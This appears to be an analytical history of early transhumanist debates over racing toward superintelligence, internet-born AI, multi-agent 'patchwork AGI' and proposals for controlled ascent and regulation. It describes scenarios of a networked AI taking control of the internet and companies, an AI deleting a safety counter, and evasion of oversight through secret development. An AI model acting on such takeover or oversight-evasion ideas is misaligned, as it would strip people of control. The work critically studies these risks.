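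The remaining fallbacks were more desperate. Doctors might attach tiny devices to a person's neurons to make someone intelligent enough to write the AI, although Yudkowsky noted that weapons would probably come first, since working inside a body is harder than working in open air. People might learn from brain scans to notice their own rationalisations, and a frightened government might conceivably hand them power because they were hard to corrupt, though he called this handover a fringe possibility. He also thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might start a nuclear war, which would set civilisation back ten to fifty years. In that case, he thought, people should preserve their knowledge of AI, perhaps in Australia, so that AI would have a better chance in the second race.

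### Brown's four scenarios

Billy Brown had offered to help with Yudkowsky's AI project, but he was less sure about how nanotechnology would develop. On 8 January 1999 he posted four scenarios for the next century. They depend mainly on whether nanotechnology comes after "automated engineering", his term for an AI that can turn a request for a device into a working design. "Open-ended enhancement" means that intelligence can keep improving itself without reaching an early limit.

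| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Transcendence | People can build a sentient AI that is capable of open-ended enhancement, and they do so before enhanced humans become important. | The AI becomes vastly superhuman and decides what happens to humanity. |
| Nanotech Doomsday | Automated engineering is much easier than nanotechnology and arrives well before it. Computers can design advanced nanotechnology years before anyone has a general-purpose assembler. | The first nanotechnology overturns society at once. Chaos and nanowar probably follow, perhaps with no survivors. |
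| Hard Takeoff | Automated engineering and nanotechnology are about equally difficult and develop together. The computers are again ready years early, and a whole society working together can achieve open-ended enhancement. | Almost every technology starts to improve as fast as computers do. The first superintelligences appear within ten years, possibly much sooner. |
| Soft Takeoff | Automated engineering is harder than nanotechnology, or nanotechnology arrives before fast computers, or both. A whole society can achieve open-ended enhancement. | The first nanotechnology is specialised and takes decades to mature. People have time to get used to it before they become superintelligent. |

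Brown bet on the hard takeoff, with AI Transcendence as his second choice. In his scenarios, if designers get far ahead of builders, they accumulate plans for machines that nobody can make yet. The first working assembler then turns all those plans into real machines at once, which is why he associated early automated engineering with doomsday.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he would swap the outcomes of Brown's hard takeoff and doomsday scenarios. He argued that if nanotechnology and automated engineering develop together, as in the hard takeoff, the early machines will be crude and rivals will fight wars with "half-baked weapons". If the designs are ready in advance, as in the doomsday scenario, the first group to build an assembler gets mature nanotechnology immediately. It can then take over the world without much of a fight, and even evacuate the planet in an emergency. Yudkowsky added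 that, unfortunately, he expected nanotechnology to start out primitive.

Brown (1999) largely agreed, but doubted that anyone could get mature nanotechnology instantly, because the computers needed to design it would require either primitive nanotechnology or many decades of ordinary miniaturisation. He described a "danger zone" at intermediate speeds of change. If change is slow enough, society can adapt, or at least avoid destroying itself. If it is fast enough, the leader moves so far ahead that nobody can threaten it. In between, technology changes too quickly for institutions to keep up but too slowly for the inventor to solve every problem alone, so governments are likely to panic and misuse the technology they have.

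This seriously challenges the idea that slower is always safer. If danger is greatest at intermediate speeds, slowing a very fast transition a little could make it worse, and only a large slowdown would help. But whether a very fast transition is safe depends on who wins. Brown and Yudkowsky were asking how to avoid a war, and a quick victory by a brutal government would avoid one. The winner also needs a lead big enough to make resistance pointless, and Gubrud thought nobody would get one. A country that tried for a quick victory and fell short would end up in the dangerous intermediate range.

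On 11 January Brown (1999) wrote that such a lead would require automated engineering to be very easy, nanotechnology to be manageable to design but very hard to build, and computers to be very fast. The first group with an assembler could then use its stored designs to build better computers, use those to design better nanotechnology, and stay ahead until it reached physical limits. Another contributor thought the world already had easy automated engineering and fast computers, at least to some degree, and objected that designers have always been ahead of builders, as when Leonardo drew tanks. Brown asked whether Leonardo could have designed a space shuttle. He argued that advanced nanotechnology is so complex that nobody would get past the first steps without automated design. He also saw no obvious reason for construction to lag decades behind the designs, so he did not think the full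 combination was especially likely.

Brown's mechanism creates a problem for Yudkowsky's plan that neither seems to have raised in these exchanges. The plan depended on spreading AI tools for software design around the world. Such tools are a step towards automated engineering, which would bring advanced nanotechnology closer. Hurrying AI to beat nanotechnology may therefore hurry both, and it is not obvious that the gap between them would close.

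### Three objections

Brown did not share Yudkowsky's despair about nanotechnology. On 5 January he pointed out that the Foresight Institute had thought a good deal about how to prevent grey goo. He also thought nuclear war would be terrible but not final, since even the arsenals of the time could only set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades. In his list of scenarios he treated easy grey goo as implausible. If it turned out to be easy, he wrote, AI Transcendence would be the only way to avoid "getting eaten". He thereby conceded that Yudkowsky's argument would work if its premise were true.

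By March 1999 Brown gave humanity a very good chance of surviving without an early seed AI, because he thought progress would then be gradual and no single superhuman being would become invincible. He still wanted to go faster, because he did not expect superintelligences to be a threat and more people would die the longer it took to reach practical immortality. This argument for haste depends on AI being safe, whereas Yudkowsky's was meant to work even if AI had only a 50% chance of being safe.

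Eugene Leitl, another Extropian, attacked the remedy in a message that Brown quoted on 1 September 1999, writing that "rushing AI is at least as bad as rushing nano". The plan relied on the best case, in which the first being to become superhuman holds back so that everyone else can join it. Leitl thought it foolish to count on this, especially since the being might not be human.

Brown replied that the outcome depended on how hard intelligence is to build, and had "absolutely nothing to do with the decisions we make". If minds are too complex for people to understand, AI will improve slowly and enhanced humans may stay in charge. If an AI can understand its own program, the Singularity will be rapid and humanity will have no chance to keep up. He thought the slow version was somewhat more likely. In the same message, however, he said he wanted to help build AI as insurance against getting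 the rapid version wrong, which is worth doing only if decisions do matter.

Leitl answered that nobody needs to understand a mind to make one, because evolution produced minds without any understanding. He expected AI to come from artificial evolution, probably well before uploading, and thought that a nonhuman mind that could improve itself would be very dangerous to build. He also believed that once such a process is under way, its starting conditions do not affect the result. If so, it would not help for well-meaning people to start it first. Leitl may have been wrong about evolution, but his objection does not depend on that, because a race to build AI is useful only if the winner can control what it builds. Yudkowsky's own coin flip shows that he was far from sure the winner could.

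The best-known objection came from outside the lists. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that things that copy themselves can quickly get out of control, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Small groups might soon be able to make them using knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He expected the breakthrough that makes assemblers possible within twenty years, and agreed that destructive uses would be easier than constructive ones. But he also considered AI dangerous, so he had no reason to race towards it.

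Joy also rejected the other ways out. Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the survivors might take their problems with them. The only realistic alternative he saw was to "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. His precedent was the United States, which gave up biological weapons unilaterally, reasoning that other countries and terrorists could easily copy whatever it developed. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed. For the new technologies, he proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct requiring scientists to report violations.

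Drexler's objections from 1986 still apply to much of this. Joy himself wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes less distinguishable from legitimate work, and that the new technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses. He called the problem difficult but soluble, but did not really show how to solve it. His precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme that violated it.

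Yet even if nobody could stop nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky assumed, partial relinquishment might still have slowed it down. He needed AI to come before nanotechnology, and delaying nanotechnology could achieve that as well as hurrying AI could. An imperfect agreement that held back assemblers by ten years would have closed the gap he was worried about.

### What happened to the deadline

Yudkowsky's preferred target of 2005 passed, as did 2008, when he expected the Singularity, and the main target of 2010. In a 2005 newsletter that the IEET published, self-described experts on advanced nanotechnology felt safe in saying that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. Joy's twenty years and Yudkowsky's 95% range both ran out in 2020, and as of December 2026 nobody has built an assembler.

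People disagree about why. Drexler's proposals have had scientific critics, including the physicist Richard Jones. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy distinguishes the small mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation* from a more conservative idea, atomically precise manufacturing, and reports that Drexler is less certain of his analysis of the assemblers. Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with him (2015) describe the conservative version as arrays of tiny devices that guide reactive molecules into place. Drexler has also blamed politics. In a letter added to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade after the public misread his comments on replicating assemblers.

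If the critics are right, the technology was much harder than Yudkowsky assumed, or impossible in its original form. If Drexler is right, the delay also counts against a second premise, that nobody could stop the field, because its loss of reputation would have stalled it without any treaty or inspections. Both explanations may be partly true, but the second is hard to reconcile with the view that only a world government could slow a technology down.

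The fear of grey goo faded too, once Drexler had dropped self-copying machines from his account of manufacturing. In 1986 he had relied on safety features, such as counters that limit the number of copies and a need for artificial "vitamins" found only in the laboratory. In the version he and Chris Phoenix proposed in 2004, small factories make products, including parts for more factories, but no component can move about on its own, feed on natural materials or mutate. This leaves no free-living replicator to contain. Somebody could still build one on purpose, which is why *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that the threat remains and that the world would need a nanotechnological immune system. But the accident Yudkowsky had predicted in January 1999, in which naive researchers ruin the planet, became much less plausible. Phoenix and Drexler considered weapons the greater problem,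 as Yudkowsky did by the time he wrote the plan.

Yudkowsky eventually gave up the argument for haste. Under the plan, an AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". In essays he posted in 2008, he called it a youthful mistake to have assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. If that assumption is false, getting to superintelligence first is no protection, because a powerful mind with the wrong goals would be catastrophic. He now wants governments to agree on the kind of regulation he once told his supporters to evade. In 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares argued for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

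The premise that nanotechnology would arrive soon clearly failed. That was enough to defeat the plan, since without a deadline there was no reason to accept a coin flip. Nobody has tested whether the first uses would be destructive, because there have not been any. The claim that only a superintelligence could prevent disaster was never well supported, and it looks worse given Yudkowsky's later view that superintelligence is itself a likely cause of disaster.

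The argument is still valid in form. Hurrying is reasonable if another danger is close, if only a superintelligence can deal with it, and if a hurried superintelligence would be less dangerous than what it prevents. Someone could make the same case today about engineered diseases, but they would need much better evidence than Yudkowsky had about when the danger will arrive, and they would have to show that faster AI does not bring it closer. Nanotechnology now looks like a bad candidate, because if AI is what finally designs a working assembler, as Brown's scenarios suggest it could be, speeding up AI will also bring the assembler sooner.

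## Superintelligence emerging from the internet

Yudkowsky's seed AI would have had builders who knew what they were trying to make. Other writers of the 1990s thought superintelligence might instead arise from the internet, as a combination of networked computers and their users, with nobody in charge. Such a transition would be harder to slow down or coordinate, because there would be no project to delay and no builder to sign an agreement.

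In 1993, Vinge suggested that large networks, together with "their associated users", might "wake up". He thought that people's use of the internet as a joint human and machine tool was advancing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification, and might lead to the Singularity before anything else did. His example was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that the computers of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if their administrators had not been able to ask this "group mind" for help. He also imagined networked chips in so many everyday objects that all our artefacts might seem to wake at once. In his 2005 talk, he listed the internet coming to life as a separate route from intelligence amplification.

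On Usenet, a crowd could solve problems that its members could not solve alone. But the members still read and typed at human speed, so Usenet gives little indication of how a network could become superhuman quickly. A runaway requires a way for the network to improve itself, and Vinge did not describe one.

### From collaboration to takeover

In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), Dan Clemmensen, another of the Extropians, thought that nanotechnology, genetic engineering, neural implants and AI could each lead to the Singularity. He thought the most likely route was a collaboration between a computer system and one or more people. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, and show the results as moving pictures that a person could take in as fast as a video game.

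This route appealed to him because it needed no breakthrough in understanding the mind, and because each part had immediate practical uses, so people could develop it a step at a time. He thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough, with a joystick and a microphone for the human's side of the conversation, and that only the software was missing.

The threshold would come when the combination, which he called the ">Web", became slightly better than the most intelligent human at "technical creativity". After that he expected three stages:

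1. The >Web rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably the whole internet. This takes a few hours at most.
2. It gains control of companies and has them build machine tools and more computers. A planner of human ability would need between a few days and three weeks for this, but the >Web might need only hours.
3. It builds nanotechnological assemblers, and its growth passes beyond human comprehension.

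Clemmensen called the final result S and declined to guess what it would do.

His scenario combines a slow approach with a hard takeoff, since years of ordinary commercial progress lead up to a few weeks of upheaval. Its weak point is that the >Web can't go faster than the people in it can make decisions. To finish the first stage in hours, it would have to do without them, which would require the computer-only intelligence that Clemmensen had wanted to avoid because of the gaps in AI research. He also didn't estimate how much more creative a program becomes when it runs more efficiently on the same machines.

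Nobody has to plan Clemmensen's scenario, but it still ends with a single superintelligence in control. In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, a message to the Extropians in May 1998, he wrote that the first superintelligence would very likely start as one human and one computer. It would improve its computer half so fast that he saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first took over the world. Vinge's waking network is spread out from the beginning, whereas Clemmensen's superintelligence starts in one place and then spreads.

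### A few weeks without food deliveries

Clemmensen accepted that S might end all human life. He thought people should not worry about this, because S would do it only "after due consideration" and nobody could prevent S from arising. He was more interested in the early phase, when he thought people might still be able to reduce the danger.

One danger was that frightened people or organisations would try to stop the process. The mildest method would be shutting down all computers, or at least all networks. By then nearly all economic activity would depend on the network, so a shutdown would cause havoc and probably civil unrest or war. It would also be unlikely to work once the >Web controlled more than a few computers.

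Another risk was that people would realise their work no longer mattered and stop turning up. This would do no harm in many jobs, but people would still have to run power stations and deliver food during the transition, which might last several weeks. The >Web could eventually make everyone richer than anyone had ever been, but people would first have to survive the transition.

Neither danger requires a hostile AI, and both depend on how long the transition takes. If it lasted an afternoon, nobody would go hungry. If it lasted ten years, governments could arrange for machines to take over essential work before people left it. A few weeks is long enough for supplies to run out but too short to reorganise them. This is another case of Brown's "danger zone" at intermediate speeds. Preparation would help even if nobody could slow the transition. For example, a government could store food or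 decide in advance which networks must stay on.

Clemmensen's remaining worry was the people in the first collaboration. If they were racist, fascist, communist or fundamentalist, he wrote, the >Web might "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas.

### Why sooner seemed better

Clemmensen nevertheless wanted people to bring about the Singularity as early as possible. He reasoned that it is inevitable, and that delay is probably futile if it will be bad. If it will be good, he argued, delay means losing people, species and ecosystems that it could have saved.

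He also estimated that the >Web could discover within an hour what humanity would discover in the next five years. He concluded that most other research was a waste of resources, and that a purely rational society would put everything it could spare into the >Web. He held back from recommending this because it would be disruptive. Yudkowsky later named a rule after him, which *The Plan to Singularity* quotes. It holds that the existing system is good enough to reach the Singularity, and that any radical change to it would probably cause upheaval and so delay the Singularity.

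Clemmensen argues for haste by comparing two choices in each possible world and concluding that hurrying is never worse. This reasoning works only if the choice doesn't affect which world people end up in. It would also imply that revising for an exam is pointless, because students who are going to fail would waste their time and students who are going to pass don't need to revise. It fails there because revising changes the chance of passing, and Clemmensen's argument fails in the same way if preparation changes the chance of a good S.

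The change would not have to be large. Yudkowsky's plan gives the world's death rate as 150,000 people a day, or about 55 million a year. Suppose that a good S would end all deaths, that a bad one would kill everyone, and that six billion people are alive, as they were around 2000. A year's delay would then lead to at most 55 million deaths. If people used that year to raise the chance of a good S by one percentage point, they would save 60 million lives on average. For anyone who also cares about future generations, an even smaller improvement would justify the delay. Delay has some value even if S is certain to be bad, because billions of people would live another year.

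Clemmensen anticipated this objection and replied that either another group would create S while the careful group was "dithering", or the careful group would succeed and then learn from S that its efforts had made no difference.

The first reply, about coordination, is a good reason for one group not to wait alone, but it is no reason to reject an agreement under which every serious group waits. The second assumes that S would end up with the same motives wherever it started. Clemmensen gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his view that S is beyond our comprehension or with his worry about the first collaborators. If a >Web with fascist aims controlled the world's computers for even a few weeks, it could do permanent harm before it outgrew those aims. It might also never outgrow them, since a mind that can rewrite itself can choose to keep its aims.

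### Yudkowsky's retreat from the internet

Yudkowsky once planned to use the internet deliberately, by running the final version of his seed AI, the "Last Program", across large numbers of connected computers. He had given this up by the time he published *The Plan to Singularity*, mainly because he thought a program spread over the internet would need a lot of publicity and be a tempting target for regulation and protest. He now planned to rent a supercomputer quietly for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. He still suggested encouraging encryption in case his supporters needed distributed computing.

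Secrecy would have avoided the panic Clemmensen feared, because people can't rush to shut down a program they don't know about. It would also have kept outsiders from objecting to a gamble whose odds Yudkowsky himself had put at fifty-fifty. A single rented machine is safer in one respect, because its owners can switch it off.

Yudkowsky kept a smaller role for the network in what he called the Planetary AI Pool, through which word processors and other programs with some built-in AI would share the useful tricks they had learned. The pool might use an enormous amount of computing power, but he doubted that it would lead to a Singularity. It would have no intelligence of its own, so it would apply that power to small adjustments and remain no cleverer than its cleverest member. He even worried that it might produce all its interesting results in the first two days.

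### Two million agents on one website

Researchers got a chance to study something like this when the website Moltbook opened in January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, but its users are AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether Moltbook's agents, by then more than two million, could do anything together that they could not do individually. The researchers counted a group as collectively intelligent only if it did better than its best member working alone.

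The researchers' own agents, disguised as ordinary users, posted tasks at three levels of difficulty. The hardest were expert-level exam questions, the next required agents to combine information from several contributors, and the easiest required only something like counting in turn. On the exam questions, the group did far worse than a single leading model working alone. On the other tasks, most posts received no reply. When agents responded to the scattered information, they could often put it together correctly, so the main obstacle was how rarely they engaged with one another.

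De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in that time. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments deep. They also cite a security firm's finding that when 1.5 million agents were registered, about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each.

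This is good evidence that connecting a very large number of capable agents does not make them superintelligent, as Yudkowsky suspected, but much weaker evidence about what networks can do when somebody organises them. Moltbook gave its agents no shared task and no reason to answer one another. As Li and colleagues point out, earlier groups of AI agents achieved collective results because their designers gave them roles, common goals and rules for taking turns; a company with work to finish has good reason to do the same.

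### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the most developed modern version of the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might divide up the work, another find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. They expect such networks to grow because a specialised agent is often cheaper than the most powerful general model, and because common communication standards let agents find and hire one another.

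A network of tools could become a general intelligence gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. In the sudden case there would be an overhang of skills, since the abilities would already exist and the new program would only have to combine them. In either case people might not notice at once, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that none of their members can solve alone.

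Clemmensen's >Web resembles this in that both grow out of products that are useful at every step, and both can include people. But he expected people to set the goals, while in the more worrying kind of patchwork the agents set the goals and hire people for narrow jobs. He was also wrong about which technology would matter. He dismissed AI research as almost entirely academic, and expected computers to contribute mainly storage, calculation and display. Neither he nor Vinge described the internet's largest contribution to AI so far, which is the text that language models learn from.

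Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the singularity they reject, although that essay lists networks and their users as a possible source of superintelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising groups, such as language, writing and law, and that the next will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They also report that some reasoning models simulate debates between points of view, and that this makes them more accurate.

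That may be how intelligence works, but it doesn't determine who controls it. The debate takes place inside a model that one company trained. An agent that makes a thousand copies of itself and combines their results may be a society in Evans and colleagues' sense, but it can still belong to a single project. So they go beyond their evidence when they warn against policies aimed at preventing a single runaway mind, which they think may never exist.

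Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They discuss "emergent agency", in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For instance, moderation programs on a social network might together shift users' politics, although each is designed only to increase engagement or filter unwanted posts. More speculatively, a group of agents might improve itself as AI research becomes automated, even if no member could do so alone. Emergent agency was the only risk in their report for which they had no case study. In February 2025 they knew of no example of it among advanced AI agents, and the Moltbook results do not provide one.

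### Governing a network

Tomašev and colleagues think a superintelligence that emerges from a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a model. They propose combining rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would work in a closed environment with a few guarded connections to the rest of the world, and each would have an identity tied to a legal owner. If activity rose suddenly, automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or pause part of the market, or all of it if necessary. Circuit breakers are a better response to a runaway than the improvised shutdown that Clemmensen feared, because people could design them in advance to keep essential services running.

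But it works only for agents inside the system, and Moltbook had no way even to verify that its accounts were autonomous agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones, and that human overseers might fail to keep up. Whoever ran the central infrastructure would also have great power, which a government, a company or the patchwork itself might seize.

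Even agents that serve their owners faithfully can come into conflict if their owners want different things, as Hammond and colleagues point out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, warns that present rules are not equipped for risks that arise from whole systems of agents. A network with nobody in charge therefore needs more coordination than a single project, and needs it earlier, because the owners of many separate agents would have to accept common rules before anyone knew that their agents had become dangerous together.

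## One prepared project, many equals or public regulation

The early writers who wanted an orderly transition disagreed about who should keep order. In 2001 Yudkowsky relied on a single project whose builders had done the safety work in advance. Billy Brown preferred a large community of rough equals who could restrain one another. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI.

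To see the differences, suppose a project has an AI that rewrites parts of its own program and usually makes about 1,000 small improvements a day. One night it makes 50,000. The programmers arrive the next morning and can't tell whether the burst is over or has barely started.

### Preparing before a takeoff is possible

Those figures come from *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute. He called an AI "Friendly" if it was benevolent towards people and stayed that way as it rewrote itself. He thought builders should have the essentials of Friendliness in place before a hard takeoff became even remotely possible.

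His example of what to avoid was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb, which it could revise and add to. In hindsight a takeoff was impossible, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody knew this when Lenat first switched it on, and there was no other safeguard. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever treated Eurisko as a risk. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had been more careful. They considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, supposedly put the odds at three in a million, and eventually wrote a paper showing that it could not happen.

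The comparison is a little unfair to Lenat, because he had no theory of self-improving programs to calculate with, as the physicists did for nuclear reactions. But without a theory he couldn't show that the risk was small, which was a reason for more caution.

Yudkowsky's main worry was that progress toward a takeoff is unconnected to progress on an AI's goals. A takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, however little work its builders have done on its goals. He also thought waiting would make things worse, because faster computers make it easier to build an AI but not a Friendly one. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became powerful enough for any AI.

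### Controlled ascent

If the AI is ready for a takeoff before its goals are, Yudkowsky wanted it to hold back while the programmers caught up. He called this temporary delay a "controlled ascent". Its simplest form is an "improvements counter", which would work like this in the case above:

1. After 10,000 improvements that nobody has checked, the program alerts the programmers.
2. At 50,000, or fifty normal days' worth, the AI stops trying to improve itself but stays awake.
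3. If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down.

The program would check the count after every improvement, because a lot could happen in an hour. If programmers were watching and saw no problem, they could approve the changes so far and let the AI continue at full speed. If they were all away for two weeks, the AI could not get far.

The counter needs no breakthrough in AI research, so Yudkowsky wanted the counter in every self-improving system, however primitive. He also explained that it would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements. An AI might also reach general intelligence within the first 50,000 improvements, or innocently mistake the counter for a bug and delete it.

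A more advanced AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and would have to agree that this was a good idea. Yudkowsky proposed building this agreement into the AI's goals. For example, further growth might be worth +1,000 to the AI while the programmers were keeping up, −100 once 50,000 unchecked improvements had accumulated, and −10,000 after 51,000. The AI would accept this because it knew that it could make mistakes and that growing too far without outside guidance might make it unfriendly.

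A controlled ascent, in which the AI agrees to slow down, works best on an AI that needs it least. If the builders have made a serious mistake in its goals, the AI may not care about becoming unfriendly. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem, since he thought an AI that fully understood the reasons for a controlled ascent could probably cope with a takeoff at any speed. He answered that a less developed AI could still accept a request to slow down from programmers it regarded as a source of guidance. That seems plausible if the AI's goals are incomplete, but much less so if they are wrong.

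The delay also has to be short. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout it. A Friendly AI would not accept a permanent delay, or a series of temporary ones that it put down to loss of nerve. At some point it would also understand the programmers well enough to predict anything they might tell it, so waiting for their input would add nothing. The project might also have rivals. Yudkowsky wanted the delay to be small compared with the usual differences in speed between projects, so that a less careful project would not gain much from it. Spending two weeks examining 50,000 improvements would use up a two-week lead, but only a small part of a six-month one.

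### What this asks of the builders

The plan requires builders who will do safety work long before they need it. Yudkowsky expected this of a nonprofit such as his own institute, which could add safeguards "just to be sure". He asked less of companies. If a company thought it had a serious chance of building a superhuman AI, he wanted it to keep the structure of the AI's goal system one step ahead of what the AI needed, and to do the 10% of the remaining work that provided 90% of the benefit. He admitted that such a company, if caught in a hard takeoff, would have a lot to do before it was even nominally ready, and might not be able to do it quickly.

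The builders also have to be ahead of their rivals. Yudkowsky hoped they would be, because he thought the most intelligent researchers would have the most advanced projects and would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He expected the safety work to take less than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would save little time by skipping it. But he thought this would change in a world with a great deal of computing power, where people could produce AI by methods such as artificial evolution. Safety would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, "but not a hundred".

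Nobody outside the project has to approve any of this. Yudkowsky thought a takeoff might proceed in public if people had got used to the idea. Otherwise, he wanted the project to call the institute's "Friendship Evangelist", an adviser the institute hoped to employ, who would tell nobody else, including Yudkowsky. The people deciding whether to continue on the morning after the 50,000 improvements would therefore be those who had spent years trying to get that far. They might decide well, but they would have strong motives to believe that their AI was ready.

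Yudkowsky thought the builders' faults would matter less because a Friendly AI would find and correct the mistaken beliefs they had given it. This helps with ordinary prejudices, but only if the AI already has a good way of telling which beliefs are mistaken. Otherwise, it may replace true beliefs with false ones.

He wanted to slow down only until the goals were ready. After that, he saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence. His orderly transition is careful preparation followed by a hard takeoff, so it counts as fast and coordinated only if a single project's internal discipline counts as coordination.

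### A community that restrains its members

Brown had objected to this kind of plan before Yudkowsky published it. In late 1998 Yudkowsky asked him whether he really trusted people more than AIs. Yudkowsky said he might trust himself, list member Mitchell Porter or the novelist Greg Egan, but would trust an AI over any of them. Brown answered that he did not trust "any single being with unlimited power". He thought humanity would have a better chance if a large community of near-equal individuals brought about the Singularity, because they would constrain one another.

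Yudkowsky preferred an AI because he believed evolution gave people a tendency to abuse power, and he saw no reason to expect that tendency in a mind that did not evolve in the same way. This is a fair point about corruption, but a machine without ambition could still be disastrous if its builders had given it the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky allowed in his own fifty-fifty estimate. Brown's objection applies to both dangers, since a community can restrain a member who is mistaken as well as one who is corrupt.

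But the members have to stay close to equal, and Brown predicted that they would rather than proposing a way to ensure it. He expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead. Whether that applies to AI depends on how fast capability grows. If two projects are a month apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 6% ahead, so the two are still roughly equal. If capability doubles every week, the leader has about twenty times the capability of its rival, and if it doubles every day, about a billion times.

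Brown saw the difficulty. On 18 January 1999 he wrote that he did not think an instant Singularity was very likely, but that people had no control over whether it would happen. All they could usefully do was make sure their seed AIs were sane, in case one of them worked. His answer for the fast case was therefore close to Yudkowsky's prepared project.

Yudkowsky had another objection, which would apply even if the members stayed equal. In Egan's novel *Diaspora*, most people live as software in separate self-governing communities called polises. Suppose each new superintelligence founds its own polis. Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that most will be good, but sooner or later one will attack everyone it can reach. If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one among the first hundred is 63%. If defences are so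 strong that no attack can succeed, the result may be worse, because a cruel polis could torture trillions of conscious beings and nobody could stop it.

The card argument shows that some member will probably turn out badly, but not that one bad member can destroy the rest. Every large human society contains murderers, and most societies survive because other people can combine against them. Brown's model needs a balance between weapons and defences in which no single aggressor can defeat everyone else and the others together can defeat any aggressor. Such a balance is possible, but nobody can choose whether it exists.

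It is also unclear who the equals would be. If they are enhanced people, as Brown may have hoped, they will at least share a history with everyone else. If they are AIs, they may restrain one another effectively but still treat ordinary people badly, just as a balance of power among empires did little for the people they colonised.

If the project has rough equals, they can respond to the 50,000 improvements by demanding an explanation, copying the method or combining to cut off the project's supplies. But they first have to find out what happened, and then they need weeks or months in which the AI is still not much stronger than they are.

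### The regulators' case

The third model came up on the SL4 list in May 2003. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build a general intelligence, thought the list's quarrel over safety stemmed from different views about takeoff speed. Some members believed one radical insight could send a single system into a hard takeoff. Others expected people to approach true AI gradually, which would make government regulation and careful peer review relevant. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

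In *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that he expected a gradual transition. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them. An AI would first have to connect words to experience, so that "horse" meant something it had seen, heard and smelled. It would then need long experience to acquire judgement, perhaps longer than people do, since more intelligent animals generally take longer to mature. The first reason now looks weak, because language models have learned to reason about many things mainly from text.

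Hibbard compared three policies. He thought prohibition, which Joy had proposed, was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth that AI creates. Most members of the list favoured no regulation. Hibbard thought this was politically impossible if the takeoff was slow, since frightened voters would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also thought it would almost certainly end in an unsafe AI, as even well-meaning institutions might compromise on safety for mildly selfish reasons. That left regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives.

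Hibbard answered several objections. One was that officials would be too stupid to understand the designs. He replied that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove to regulators that their systems were safe. Another was that regulation would slow the projects that obeyed it and let an outlaw win. He said outlaws would be slowed too, because they would have to hide large computers, talented staff and network connections. He added that the government might also start its own safe AI project. He noted that the federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, and imagined a project on a comparable scale.

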